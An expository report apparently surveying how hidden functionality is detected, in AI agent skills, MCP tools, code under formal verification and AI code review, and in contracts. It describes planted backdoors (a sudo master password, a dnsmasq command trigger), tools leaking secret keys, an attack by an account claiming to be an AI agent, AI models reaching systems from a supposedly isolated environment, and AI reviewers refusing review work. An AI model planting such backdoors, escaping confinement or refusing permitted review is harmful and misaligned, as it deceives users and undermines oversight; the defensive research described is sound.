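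CHABADA compares an app with similar apps instead of with *D*, so undisclosed behaviour looks normal if most of them share it. Two poker games stood out because they did *not* collect sensitive data, unlike the advertising-funded apps in their group. The method also depends on grouping apps correctly, and it placed a hamster game among religious wallpapers.

### Skills for AI agents

Language models can compare a description with code without using similar programs as a guide. In *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used one to check skills, which are add-on packages that give an AI agent a new ability. A skill has a SKILL.md file that tells users and the agent what the skill does, and it often contains code as well. The researchers collected 22,515 entries from Anthropic, OpenAI and two community sites in March 2026. After they removed duplicates and skills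 without code they could analyse, 4,556 remained.

They distinguish two kinds of undisclosed behaviour. A skill may perform an undeclared operation, such as reading a password, or it may connect operations in an undeclared way, such as sending that password to an outside server. In one example, the description mentions only reading some files and running a fixed analysis, but the code also reads a secret key and uses it in a request to an outside address. They call a description "coarser", not inconsistent, if the code merely adds detail to a declared ability, as when a skill described as producing a report saves it under a particular file name.

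To decide which operations matter for security, two of the researchers read the descriptions of 920 skills and arrived at 11 categories:

- reading files, writing files and running system commands
- using the network, outside programming interfaces, and passwords or other secrets
- installing or changing software components, and using system permissions
- security controls, logging and infrastructure such as health checks

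Their tool, SkillScope, first searches the code for calls that belong to one of the categories, such as `os.getenv(`, which can read a secret key from the computer's settings. Each call becomes a node in a graph. SkillScope then draws an edge between two nodes if data or control can pass from one to the other, even through several intermediate variables or, in some cases, another file. For a skill that processes PDFs, this produced 250 nodes and 301 edges from eight files. Finally, the language model GPT-5 receives the description, the graph and the list of categories, and checks whether the description covers each node and edge.

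The nodes keep the original code as well as its category. Reading a private key and reading a table of data are both file reads, so a model that saw only the category couldn't tell them apart.

SkillScope flagged 487 of 4,556 skills. Two researchers, who did not see its verdicts, reviewed the full set independently and agreed that 413 of the flagged skills were inconsistent. They also found 15 that SkillScope had missed, bringing the total with undisclosed behaviour to 428 (9.4%). SkillScope's precision was therefore 84.8% and its recall 96.5%, and it wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the other skills. Another 1,106 skills (24.3%) merely had a coarser description.

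Half of the 74 false alarms concerned details the description already covered. For example, SkillScope flagged a specific file path although the description mentioned reading and processing local files. Fourteen of the 15 misses happened because the list of search patterns didn't include the way the skill made a call. One such call sent a secret key to an outside service through a software library.

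The reported recall may well be too high. Each reviewer spent about nine working days checking roughly 500 skills a day, or less than a minute per skill in an eight-hour day. At that speed, the reviewers probably overlooked some behaviour, and the figures don't include anything that both they and SkillScope missed. The reviewers also agreed with SkillScope on all 1,106 coarser descriptions, which is surprising for a boundary that He and colleagues call subjective.

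In a random sample of 300 skills, 38 of them inconsistent, the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| What the model received with the description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and categories | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Graph only | 72.3% | 89.5% |
| Source code and categories | 90.9% | 79.0% |
| Source code only | 66.0% | 81.6% |

Without the categories, the model treated too many harmless details as undisclosed, and false alarms rose from 5 to 13. Without the graph, it missed 8 inconsistent skills instead of 2, mostly because it failed to connect operations in different parts of the code. The numbers are small, but the result makes sense because a skill can contain a lot of code unrelated to security, and the graph leaves it out.

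The 9.4% is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious. In the largest group, 212 of the 413 confirmed cases, a skill read secret keys and sent them to an outside service. In some of these, the description mentioned the service but not the key. A user who had set up that key for that service would hardly be surprised, so such a case belongs to *H* but is not hidden functionality in the full sense. In another 91 cases, a skill passed a user's input or local files to system commands, which is more worrying because those commands could do almost anything.

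### Tools that a model chooses by their description

Descriptions matter even more when an AI model selects a tool by reading them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard through which programs called MCP servers offer tools to a model. The model reads each tool's name, input format and description, but not its code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, separated what a tool is for from its effects on the surrounding system. With Φ for functions and Ψ for effects, a tool is inconsistent if

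Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) is not a subset of Ψ(claimed).

The functions must match exactly, so a missing feature counts as an inconsistency. Effects only have to stay within what the description declares. This gives seven categories, which the researchers illustrate with a tool for searching files:

| Category | Description | What the code does | In *H*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files | Also searches cloud storage | Yes |
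| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files | Searches local files only | No |
| Wrong function | Search local files | Deletes the file | Yes |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches local files | Unclear |
| Heavy use of resources | Search local files | First indexes the whole disk | Yes |
| Lasting change | Search local files | Opens the folder to all users | Yes |
| Data leak | Search local files | Uploads the search terms | Yes |

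DCIChecker collects the code behind each MCP tool by following function calls up to three levels deep, and lists the sensitive operations in it. It then asks a Claude model whether the description and code are consistent and, separately, whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt asks the model to weigh the two explanations. The wording of the question had a large effect. On a sample of real tools, asking only about consistency found 47% of the mismatches with 96% precision, while asking only about inconsistency found all of them with 79% precision. Combining the prompts found 97% with 96% precision.

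DCIChecker could compare descriptions with code for 17,030 of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 11.2% of those it could compare and 9.93% of all the tools. The flagged tools came from 35% of the servers.

In a sample of 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had not, there were 8 false alarms and 5 misses. Flagged tools are heavily overrepresented in this sample, so its 97% recall does not carry over to the full collection. If the same 2.5% miss rate held across all 15,123 unflagged tools, DCIChecker would have missed about 380 cases. With some 1,830 correct alarms, its recall on the whole collection would be nearer 83%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five misses.

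Much of what DCIChecker found was not hidden functionality. Overclaimed functions were the most common category, at 35.4% of cases, and undeclared effects on the surrounding system made up 24.8%. Counting only each tool's main problem, between 3% and 7% of the tools with a usable description did something undisclosed. One tool was described as only echoing a message but also returned a secret key. Another was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. A third submitted orders to a currency exchange without the confirmation step in its description.

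General security scanners mostly missed these problems. In the sample with 197 inconsistent real tools, Bandit flagged 34 and Semgrep 5.

### Vague descriptions

Neither SkillScope nor DCIChecker infers intent, which is sensible because an outdated description can look the same as a deliberately misleading one. But He and colleagues assume that developers are not trying to evade the check, so SkillScope's recall doesn't show how well it would find a function deliberately hidden from it.

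The easiest way to keep a function out of the comparison is to write a broad description, which takes no technical skill and makes *D* larger and *H* smaller. A promise to "manage files and connect to services as needed" arguably covers reading a private key and sending it away. Shi and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, but DCIChecker was worst at recognising it, finding 26 of 40 artificial examples, compared with at least 38 of 40 in every other category. A reviewer should therefore settle what a vague sentence permits before comparing it with the code, and ask for limits such as which files and which servers.

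When an AI system writes both the program and its documentation, the user's original request is often a better standard than the documentation, because the system cannot change the request afterwards to cover extra behaviour. But requests tend to be short and leave many reasonable choices open. Extra behaviour is no longer hidden if the documentation describes it, but the user still has to read the documentation to find it.

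### From description to proof

A specification states what a program should do in mathematically precise conditions instead of ordinary sentences. In formal verification, a developer or automatic tool tries to prove that the program meets these conditions for every possible input. The proof is broken into small logical steps, and another program checks that each step follows from earlier ones.

This approach has a great advantage over testing, because nobody has to find the trigger. Suppose that the specification for sudo's password check requires that

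for every password *p*: if the result is "success", then *p* matches the stored record.

The original check satisfies this. The proof fails once the lines are added, because the result for *p* = `let_me_in` is "success" whatever the record contains. The proof would also fail if the program compared a scrambled version of the password with a fixed value. No fuzzer could guess the matching password, but the verifier still couldn't prove that no such password exists, as the proof requires. The reviewer would then see which condition remained unproved.

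A proof covers only what the specification requires, and requirements that look complete often aren't. A natural specification for a sorting function is that its output must be in order. If the output is *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *yₙ*, then

*y*₁ ≤ *y*₂ ≤ … ≤ *yₙ*.

The following function meets it perfectly:

```python
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The missing requirement is that the output must be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each as often as before. For a list of numbers, the two conditions together leave exactly one correct output. But this function still meets both:

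```python
def sort(numbers):
    upload(numbers)
    return sorted(numbers)
```

The specification describes only the returned list, so it neither requires nor forbids the upload. In the MCP study's terms, it defines the function but not the effects. This matters a great deal because much hidden functionality consists of effects alongside a correct result, as when the payment program charges the right amount but also emails the card numbers.

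### Limits on effects and on information

A specification can close this gap by listing the effects a function may have and forbidding all others. Verification languages let programmers declare which parts of memory a function may change, and the verifier rejects any other change. Some programming languages also record in a function's type whether it can use files or the network. The sorting function is allowed no effects, so its call to `upload` fails the check regardless of what it sends or how rarely it runs.

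Many programs need effects to do their work, however. A payment program has to contact the bank, and a rule that permits network use would permit the email to the developer too. What matters there is which information reaches whom. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated the standard requirement, noninterference, in 1982. If *s* is a program's secret input, *p* its public input and *out* what an outsider can observe, then

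for all *s*, *s*′ and *p*: *out*(*s*, *p*) = *out*(*s*′, *p*).

Changing the secret must not change anything the outsider sees. In the payment program, the card number is the secret and the developer is the outsider. Two payments that differ only in the card number produce different emails, so the program violates the requirement.

Noninterference also covers indirect influence. A program could leak a secret by sending "yes" if its first digit is even and "no" otherwise, without copying any digit. Taint analysis can miss this for the same reason it misses the sudo backdoor. The leak still violates noninterference, because a run with an even first digit and a run with an odd one would send different messages.

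Noninterference is often too strict. A login screen reveals something about the stored password when it rejects a wrong guess, so real specifications need exceptions, and a reviewer has to examine each one. The result also depends on what *out* includes. If it covers messages but not timing, a program can pass while leaking a secret through the length of its pauses. Noninterference also doesn't forbid effects that involve no secret, such as a telnet server that starts with the device.

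### What proof costs

seL4 is the usual example of how far full verification can go. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of the computer. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that every behaviour of its C code is one that its specification allows. In other words, they proved that *H* is empty, at least for the kinds of behaviour that the specification covers. They and their colleagues later proved that the kernel enforces access rights and, in a suitable configuration, a form of noninterference. They also extended the proof from the C code to the binary for some processors, so that it no longer relied on the compiler.

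The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. The original proof took about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code, and some 20 person-years, including work on the methods and tools. At the same ratio, the million-line Rust version of Bun would need 23 million lines of proof, and Bun's developers would first have to write down exactly what the program should do. The kernel proof also assumes, among other things, that the processor works as documented, and the noninterference result doesn't cover leaks through timing.

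AI systems may considerably reduce the effort of proving programs correct, because the checker rejects a wrong proof and the system can try again. In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They reported success rates of 82% in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which is for Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Models have improved since, so these figures probably understate what is possible in 2026. But most of the tasks were small, self-contained functions, so the results are weak evidence of how models would do on a program the size of Bun. The models also received the specification, whereas a user who asks an agent for a program usually has none.

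### Who checks the specification

If the AI system also writes the specification, a valid proof shows only that the program meets the system's own specification. A system that wrote the second sorting function could attach a valid proof that the output is in order and contains the right numbers. The human reviewer no longer has to read the program or the proof, but still has to read the specification and notice what it leaves out.

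A sorting program is easy to specify because it needs only two conditions and a list of permitted effects. Larger programs are harder to specify. The top-level specification of seL4 has nearly 5,000 lines, more than half as many as its C code. Those lines are more abstract than C, and a reader needs training in formal logic to follow them.

Several checks on a specification can help, though none is complete. A reviewer can check whether it accepts deliberately bad programs, such as the function that returns an empty list, and whether it rejects wrong outputs for inputs whose correct output is known. Another person or a different model can write a second specification from the same request. Where the two disagree, the request was unclear or one specification left something out. For a large specification, it helps to prove short general statements about it, such as "no program can read another's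 memory without permission", and have people read those, as the seL4 team did with access rights.

The reviewer should also look for assumptions. Verification languages let a programmer mark a statement as true without proving it, which is useful while a proof is unfinished. If that statement is false, it can make almost anything provable. A specification can also leave a gap by requiring correct behaviour only for inputs that meet some condition. It then allows any behaviour for all other inputs, which could include `let_me_in`. A search tool can list every unproved statement and every such condition, so this is one of the easier checks.

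### Blocking effects without finding them

A user can also prevent an undeclared effect without knowing whether the program contains one. If the sorting program runs without network access, the upload fails. The permissions serve as a description that the computer enforces. For the effects they control, the program can't do anything outside *D*, even if it contains the code to do so.

Shi and colleagues recommend this for MCP tools whose behaviour is uncertain or risky, together with limits on outgoing data and a confirmation step before consequential actions. For example, the echo tool they describe couldn't reveal a secret key that wasn't in its environment. The exchange tool would have to wait for approval if the confirmation step were in the user's software rather than in the tool. The supposedly local PDF converter would stop working without a network connection, so the user would learn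 that it wasn't local.

Restricting permissions is much less useful when the hidden function needs the same permissions as the declared one. Sudo must be able to act as administrator, so no restriction on its permissions would stop the backdoor without also stopping sudo. The eavesdropping voice recorder needs the microphone for both functions. Limiting a payment program to the bank's server would block the email, but not a payment to the wrong account at the same bank.

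The limits must also be tight, and users are bad at setting them. Everyone who installed the London restaurant guide had approved its access to their accounts. Gorla and colleagues ask why a user would find such a request suspicious, citing studies in which almost 30% of Android apps requested more permissions than they used. A better default is to grant only what the description clearly requires and add permissions when something fails.

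Finally, the software that enforces the permissions must be reliable. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had been in a supposedly isolated environment. A proof on the scale of seL4 is most useful here, because a verified kernel of under 10,000 lines can confine a much larger unverified program, as long as the access rights are configured correctly.

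## What do AI reviewers find in code?

An AI reviewer reads code and judges whether it looks right, much as a person would, but it can read far more. It doesn't need a rule for a known mistake, a trigger or a formal specification. Many teams already depend on AI review, including the company that wanted AI to double its engineers' output. Two trials from 2026 measured how often AI agents find dangerous code that someone has planted. In one, the best agents found about half of the backdoors. In the other, the weakest of three reviewers caught 85% of the defects.

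### Backdoors in compiled programs

The first trial is BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the software company Quesma. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe it in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They added backdoors by hand to open-source network programs, then compiled them. The agents received only the binary and some free analysis tools, chiefly Ghidra and Radare2, which translate machine code back into rough source code. Compiling discards most of the original names and structure, so the translation is full of labels like `FUN_00130550`.

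In most tasks the agent had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor, so correctly guessing that a backdoor existed earned no credit. In a few others, it had to say which of three binaries had a backdoor. This was no easier, though Grabowski and colleagues had expected it to be. They had not tried hard to hide the backdoors, and they think a skilled human analyst would find them fairly easily, but they didn't test that.

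In one successful run, Claude Opus 4.5 found within five minutes that a web server ran any command sent in an undocumented field of a web request. It first searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the system functions that each part of the program uses and noticed one that runs shell commands. It traced which function made the call, read the translated code and confirmed that the main program used it.

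The function's original name, which mentions a "debug header", was still in the file, and the model cited it as a reason for suspicion. Grabowski and colleagues describe their programs as stripped of such names, so this case was probably easier than most.

The second run was on dnsmasq, a small server that assigns network addresses to devices over the DHCP protocol. Seven added lines made it run any command that arrived in a certain field of a DHCP message. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model with a higher overall score, found the right function and the call that starts a shell. It then concluded that this was probably how dnsmasq normally runs its scripts, and moved on to other functions without returning to this one.

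That guess was plausible, because dnsmasq has a feature for running scripts. But the model never checked the source of the command, which was a message that any device on the network could send. Taint analysis, the static method that follows data from an outside source to a sensitive operation, makes this check. A person reading an AI review can make it too, by not accepting "this is legitimate" until the review names the source of the data.

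Opus 4.6 solved 49% of the backdoor tasks, the best result in the original trial. Gemini 3 Pro solved 44% and Opus 4.5 solved 37%. On clean binaries, the models falsely reported a problem 28% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, claimed that one server would execute whatever a user typed as a cache setting. In the source code, the server checks that the setting is a number and never executes it. Grabowski and colleagues want a false alarm rate below 0.001% for practical malware detection, since nearly all software is clean.

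Later models reduced false alarms much more than they improved recall. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, reports 49% recall and 17% false alarms for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex reached 46% recall with no false alarms at the "xhigh" setting, which lets the model reason for longer. That is the most encouraging result on the page, but it is based on few clean programs, because the benchmark has only 33 tasks and just one of its three categories tests for false alarms.

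Without the xhigh setting, GPT-5.2-Codex found far fewer of the backdoors, at 9%. Newer models were not reliably better, as GPT-5.4 found only 18% at xhigh. In late November 2026 the page still listed none of the models released that autumn, so these scores may well understate what current systems can do.

The tools also limited the scores. Every leading model that Grabowski and colleagues checked could operate Ghidra and Radare2, but the tools failed on programs written in Go. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load one 50-megabyte web server and then produced wrong output, while a commercial alternative took five minutes and produced usable code. The researchers therefore excluded Go, and the results cover C programs and one Rust program.

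A fuzzer might do better than an AI agent on backdoors like these two. Both backdoors start a new process when they receive a short fixed value, and the fuzzing tool ROSA found a file server's backdoor through an unusual system call of that kind. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have run fuzzers and AI agents on the same programs.

### Defects in changes to source code

The second trial, CyberDual, gave reviewers source code. Yang and colleagues had AI agents plant defects in 14 widely used C and C++ libraries, including curl and xz. All the defects were memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't and can often be exploited by attackers. The final set had 1,088 defects, each shown to work by a test input that crashed the altered program but not the reference version.

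Three agentic reviewers then examined the changes without seeing the test inputs. Two used Anthropic's Claude Code, one with Sonnet 5 and the other with Opus 4.8, and the third used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6-Sol. They could search, compile and run the project. They were told that most changes were safe, and were instructed to reject any change containing an exploitable memory-safety defect and to repair whatever they rejected.

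The researchers ignored what the reviewers wrote and ran the test input again on the code they left behind. A reviewer had caught the defect if the program still compiled and no longer crashed. Undoing the whole change didn't count. Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the defects, Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. The share they missed depended heavily on the setting:

| What the reviewer examined | Defects | Sonnet 5 missed | Opus 4.8 missed | GPT-6-Sol missed | Missed by all three |
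|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change, written for an assigned task | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% | 0 |
| One change, whose author had the project's own fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| A batch of 50 to 199 changes | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |
| All settings | 1,088 | 14.3% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 28 |

The batches most closely match the problem of reviewing more code than anyone can read with full attention, and even the best reviewer missed about one in six of their defects. But the batches and the single changes contained different defects, so the table alone can't show that length caused the misses.

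Yang and colleagues tested this separately with 143 of the batch defects. Sonnet 5 reviewed each one twice, once with the full history and once with only the altered changes and those that depended on them. The final code was identical both times. Sonnet 5 caught 114 defects (80%) with the full history and 129 (90%) with the shortened one. It caught 21 only with the shortened history and 6 only with the full one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The harmless surrounding changes therefore lowered this reviewer's detection rate by about ten percentage points. In practice, nobody can give a reviewer only the relevant changes, because finding them is the task, but the result is a good reason to give an AI reviewer small pieces of work.

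The reviewers ranked differently on other code. In the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, which are much larger programs, Sonnet 5 caught 93 of 106 defects and GPT-6-Sol caught 85. Batches of changes to Chrome's engine were the hardest case, where GPT-6-Sol missed 12 of 17 defects and Sonnet 5 missed 8. A team that chooses a reviewer by its average score could easily pick the wrong one for its own project.

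### How the AI reviews failed

The Claude reviewers approved the change in about 80% of the cases where they missed a defect. GPT-6-Sol did so in only 21% of its misses. In the other 79%, it rejected the change but edited the wrong code, so the defect still worked. In about 90% of those cases, it never named the planted code in its report.

Whether such a rejection is a failure depends on what the team does next. If a team discards every rejected change and ignores the reviewer's repairs, a defect gets in only when the reviewer approves it. Under that rule, GPT-6-Sol would have let through at most 21 of the 1,088, or 1.9%, compared with about 12% for Sonnet 5 and 9% for Opus 4.8. GPT-6-Sol's low rate may be misleading, because Yang and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes, and a reviewer that rejected everything would score 0%.

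In roughly three approvals out of ten, the reviewer had found the defective code but misjudged it, as in the dnsmasq case. Sonnet 5 left 125 defects in place without editing anything, and in 37 of those cases its report named the planted function and judged it safe. Opus 4.8 named the right place in 29 of the 97 approvals that the researchers could trace.

In other cases, the reviewer never opened the lines containing the defect. Sonnet 5 had opened none of the planted lines 38% of the times it missed a defect in a batch. The figure was 36% for GPT-6-Sol and 11% for Opus 4.8. In every successful batch review with a usable log, the reviewer had opened at least one planted line. A team can automatically compare the lines a reviewer opened with the lines that changed, and send the reviewer back to any it skipped.

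Reviewers also tended to catch more defects when they ran the code. When Opus 4.8 reviewed a single change whose author had the project's own fix, it caught 94% of the defects when it compiled or ran something and about 70% when it didn't. The best sign of a careful review was that the reviewer wrote its own test. Sonnet 5 wrote no tests in 60% of the reviews where it missed the defect, compared with 27% of those where it caught it. These are associations, and they may arise partly because reviewers write tests when they already suspect a problem.

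The project's existing tests did not help reviewers find defects. Reviewers ran them more often in the reviews that missed a defect than in those that caught one, and the tests passed in most of those misses. In one case from xz, Sonnet 5 ran all 22 tests and about 800,000 rounds of fuzzing, never opened the altered changes, and approved them because everything had passed. The other two reviewers caught that defect.

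More effort probably helps AI reviewers, up to a point. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) studied how newer models review patches for the web framework Django that look plausible but are wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models accepted fewer of these patches at high effort than at low, but for Opus 5.5, medium effort did as well as high and cost less. Opus 5.5 accepted wrong patches more often when it could fully recall the project's real fix from its training.

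A second reviewer from another company, GPT-6-Sol, caught 69% of the defects that Sonnet 5 had missed. This is less than its 91% overall because the two reviewers' misses overlap more than they would by chance. Yang and colleagues recommend adding such a reviewer, but they don't know how many more harmless changes it would reject.

An AI reviewer can also refuse to review code. Sonnet 5 refused to review 13 of the defects even after repeated attempts, and the researchers left these out of its score. In daily use, a team needs to notice such refusals because they leave changes unreviewed. Comments and other text inside the code can also mislead an AI reviewer, as they can human readers to some extent.

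### Why the scores differ so much

The trials that produced the 49% and 91% figures differ in too many ways to show that AI reviewers are twice as good with source code, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

Source code is easier to review than compiled programs because it has names, comments and a visible structure, and models have learned from huge amounts of it. CyberDual's reviewers knew which lines had changed, whereas BinaryAudit's agents had to search for a dozen lines in programs with hundreds or thousands of functions. BinaryAudit's best scores also come from models released by early 2026, several months before some of CyberDual's reviewers.

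The kind of defect may matter just as much. CyberDual's instructions named memory-safety flaws, and a reviewer could reliably confirm a suspicion by running the program with a tool that reports illegal memory access. The agents in BinaryAudit had to look for anything malicious. A backdoor that runs a shell command doesn't crash the program, so the agent has to judge whether the program should be running that command.

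Detecting hidden functionality usually requires that judgement, so CyberDual's scores are weak evidence of whether its reviewers would have flagged the undisclosed telnet server or the payment program that emails card numbers. The backdoors in BinaryAudit are much more like these two examples.

Like CyberDual's reviewers, someone checking an AI-written program often has the source code, but like BinaryAudit's agents, they don't know what kind of problem to look for. Their chances of finding a problem might lie between the two results. A description to compare against the code, which SkillScope had, would probably improve those chances. Mentioning security helped the human reviewers in Zurich a great deal. Neither CyberDual nor BinaryAudit tested whether it also helps AI reviewers, which would be very useful to know.

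### AI review of the Linux kernel

Linux kernel developers have been arguing about an AI reviewer called Sashiko since early 2026. Sashiko's documentation reports a test on the last 1,000 changes that fixed an earlier bug. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of those bugs when it reviewed the changes that had introduced them. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, so the figure is quite impressive, but the test doesn't measure how well Sashiko finds bugs that people normally catch. The bugs were also ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

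Sashiko's false alarm rate is disputed. Its makers put it "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describe most of the false alarms as a grey area. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) summarises the debate among maintainers. Andrew Morton, who wants to make the tool mandatory for memory management changes, cites a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes objects that this figure counts whole reviews, not individual comments.

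The share of reviews that contain a correct comment can be much higher than the share of comments that are correct. Suppose every review contains three comments, and 60% of reviews include exactly one correct comment while the rest include none. Then only 20% of the comments (0.6 / 3) are correct, and a maintainer has to read five on average to find one real bug.

Other kernel developers disagree about whether this is worth the trouble. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, complained of false positives and misleading comments, and objected to the bot adding a formal statement of review that only a person can make. Theodore Tso replied in *Re: Stop false review statements* (2026) that developers had long accepted a similar testing bot from Intel because its reports were useful, and that ext4 file system developers had decided to treat Sashiko the same way. Participants in *Re: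 Introduce Sashiko* (2026), an earlier discussion on the same mailing list, had already asked for an agreed set of clean changes, which would help settle the matter.

Sashiko's output also varies from run to run, so it may find a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next. A team that can afford it could run the reviewer several times, but would then have more comments to check.

Some companies measure AI review by what developers do with the comments. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which developers marked 73.8% of the automated comments as resolved. But this only closes the discussion, and the problem may still be there. This measure would count GPT-6-Sol's repairs to the wrong code as successes.

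### AI review at Datadog

The most detailed reports on using AI reviewers day to day to look for malicious code come from Datadog, a monitoring company that built a reviewer called BewAIre for its own code and now offers the technology to customers. Datadog has an obvious interest in good results, and no outsider has checked the ones it reports. Unlike CyberDual's reviewers, BewAIre looks for any kind of malicious change.

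*Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, 2025) describes BewAIre, an LLM tool that Datadog uses to detect malicious pull requests. The first version wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones. Six months of work on the instructions and test data brought this below 0.03%. At Datadog's volume of nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, that is a drop from about 1,000 false alarms a week to about three, which people can easily check. Datadog lists the 0.03% among results on a few hundred pull requests, which are too few to measure such a low rate. The figure more likely reflects months of alerts that its staff checked by hand.

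Lamb and colleagues don't state the recall on that dataset, but they give the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the recall and the share of harmless changes that the tool correctly passes. It was above 93.5%. If almost all harmless changes passed, then

recall ≈ 2 × 93.5% − 100% = 87%,

or somewhat better. The overall accuracy of more than 99.3% sounds more impressive mainly because most of the pull requests were harmless. BewAIre did detect every malicious commit in a collection of known attacks on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, but a model may have read about some of those attacks during training.

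BewAIre's judgement got worse on very large changes, which is consistent with Sonnet 5's results when it had the full history. To address this, Datadog split each large change into pieces, reviewed them separately and flagged the whole change if any piece looked malicious. This method can miss an effect that is visible only when a reviewer connects code from two pieces.

By 2026 the company had added a second stage. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, explain that a cheap model first screens every change and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The stronger model can open other files and look up the contributor's history. If *r*₁ and *f*₁ are the recall and false alarm rate of the first stage, and *r*₂ and *f*₂ are those of the second stage on the changes it receives, then for the whole system

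recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂ and false alarm rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂.

The second stage can remove false alarms but can't catch a malicious change that the first has cleared. In a test on 690 changes, it cut false alarms from 17 to none and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%. With no false alarms left, the one remaining error must have been a malicious change that the system passed. Datadog therefore made the first stage flag changes more readily. It also added an ordinary program that checks web addresses against a list of imitations of Datadog's own, because the cheap model had accepted some of them as genuine.

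The same system also checks whole external packages. It detected 95.5% of the confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's collection. For large packages, the stronger model did best with an outline of the code and a tool for opening files as needed. Doutre and colleagues estimate that checking a median-sized package costs 2.5 cents. When attackers compromised the JavaScript package node-ipc in May 2026, BewAIre flagged the malicious version within five minutes.

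Even a fast review can come too late. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes an attack on one of Datadog's public projects on 27 February 2026 by an account that claimed to be an AI agent. BewAIre raised an alert 33 seconds after the malicious pull request opened, but an automated workflow had already run the attacker's command after 17 seconds. That attempt failed, but a second one 18 minutes later succeeded, and the attacker used it to add a harmless commit on a new branch. The workflow had permission to write to the project, but the attacker could not change the main branch because company-wide rules require a pull request for any change to it. No important secrets were at risk.

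## How do people find undisclosed provisions in long documents?

A reviewer who is unsure what a piece of code does can run it. Nobody can run a contract or a law, so a reader has to work out its effects from the words, and the words that matter may be many pages apart. A provision, meaning a clause, definition or rule with an effect of its own, can therefore be in normal type for everyone to see and still do something that the summary leaves out. This can happen in at least five ways, shown here with invented examples:

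| Kind of provision | Example | Effect that a reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distant definition | "Notice" means a message that the receiving party has countersigned | Leaving requires the other side's signature |
| Cross-reference | The right to leave is "subject to Schedule 3" | Schedule 3 charges a year's fees for leaving |
| Exception to an exception | Customers pay a leaving fee, except small firms, unless they have renewed | The contract renews itself every year, so small firms can leave free only in the first |
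| Commencement date | A limit on price rises starts in January 2030 | The contract ends in 2029 |
| Silent repeal | An amendment consists of the words "Delete clause 9" | Clause 9 was the only limit on price rises |

### A careful reading of the invented contract

The distant definition comes from the service contract at the start of this report. Clause 14 let either party leave "by thirty days' Notice", and the summary gave the same terms.

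A careful reader starts by listing the contract's defined terms, where each is defined and which clauses use it. The capital letter in clause 14 is a clue that "Notice" belongs on the list. Statutes often don't capitalise defined terms, so the reader has to search the whole text for each one. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* relays an example involving an ordinary word, from someone who works with the lawyers of the US House of Representatives. If a bill defines "state" as one of the 50 states, it can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. ACLU (2026), a report from the American Civil Liberties Union, applies graph theory to the definitions in AI bills because they do much to determine a bill's scope.

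The next step is to replace each term with its definition:

```
As written:    by thirty days' Notice
Substituted:   by thirty days' written communication that
               the receiving party has countersigned
```

Then the reader replaces each role with the name of the party it refers to. If the customer wants to leave, the supplier is the receiving party, so the supplier has to sign. If the contract also defined "written communication", the reader would substitute that too, and continue until only ordinary words were left. Substitution exposes definitions that are far from where the terms are used. It also exposes some commencement dates, because many contracts define an "Effective Date" once and use the phrase everywhere else. If the reader put the real dates on a timeline, they would see that the limit on price rises starts after the contract ends.

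A reader checking clause 14 has to follow every reference inside it and find every mention of it elsewhere, because clause 31 may begin "Notwithstanding clause 14" even if clause 14 mentions no other clause. Phrases such as "notwithstanding anything in this agreement" also affect clause 14 without naming it. These checks reveal cross-references and nested exceptions, though the exceptions are easier to understand as a list of cases. In the leaving-fee example, a firm pays if it is not small or if it has renewed.

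Following references also saves work. A document with *n* provisions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could affect each other, which is 19,900 pairs for a contract with 200 provisions. Most pairs have no connection, and the reader can find many of the connected ones through the definitions and references.

Comparing the contract with a template or an earlier version exposes unannounced repeals and changes to definitions. Suppose the supplier's previous contract defined "Notice" as "a written communication to the other party". Comparison software would mark the change in the definition but nothing in clause 14, so the reader would have to go back to the list of terms to see which clauses the change affects. If the supplier's template already required the countersignature, the comparison would show no change.

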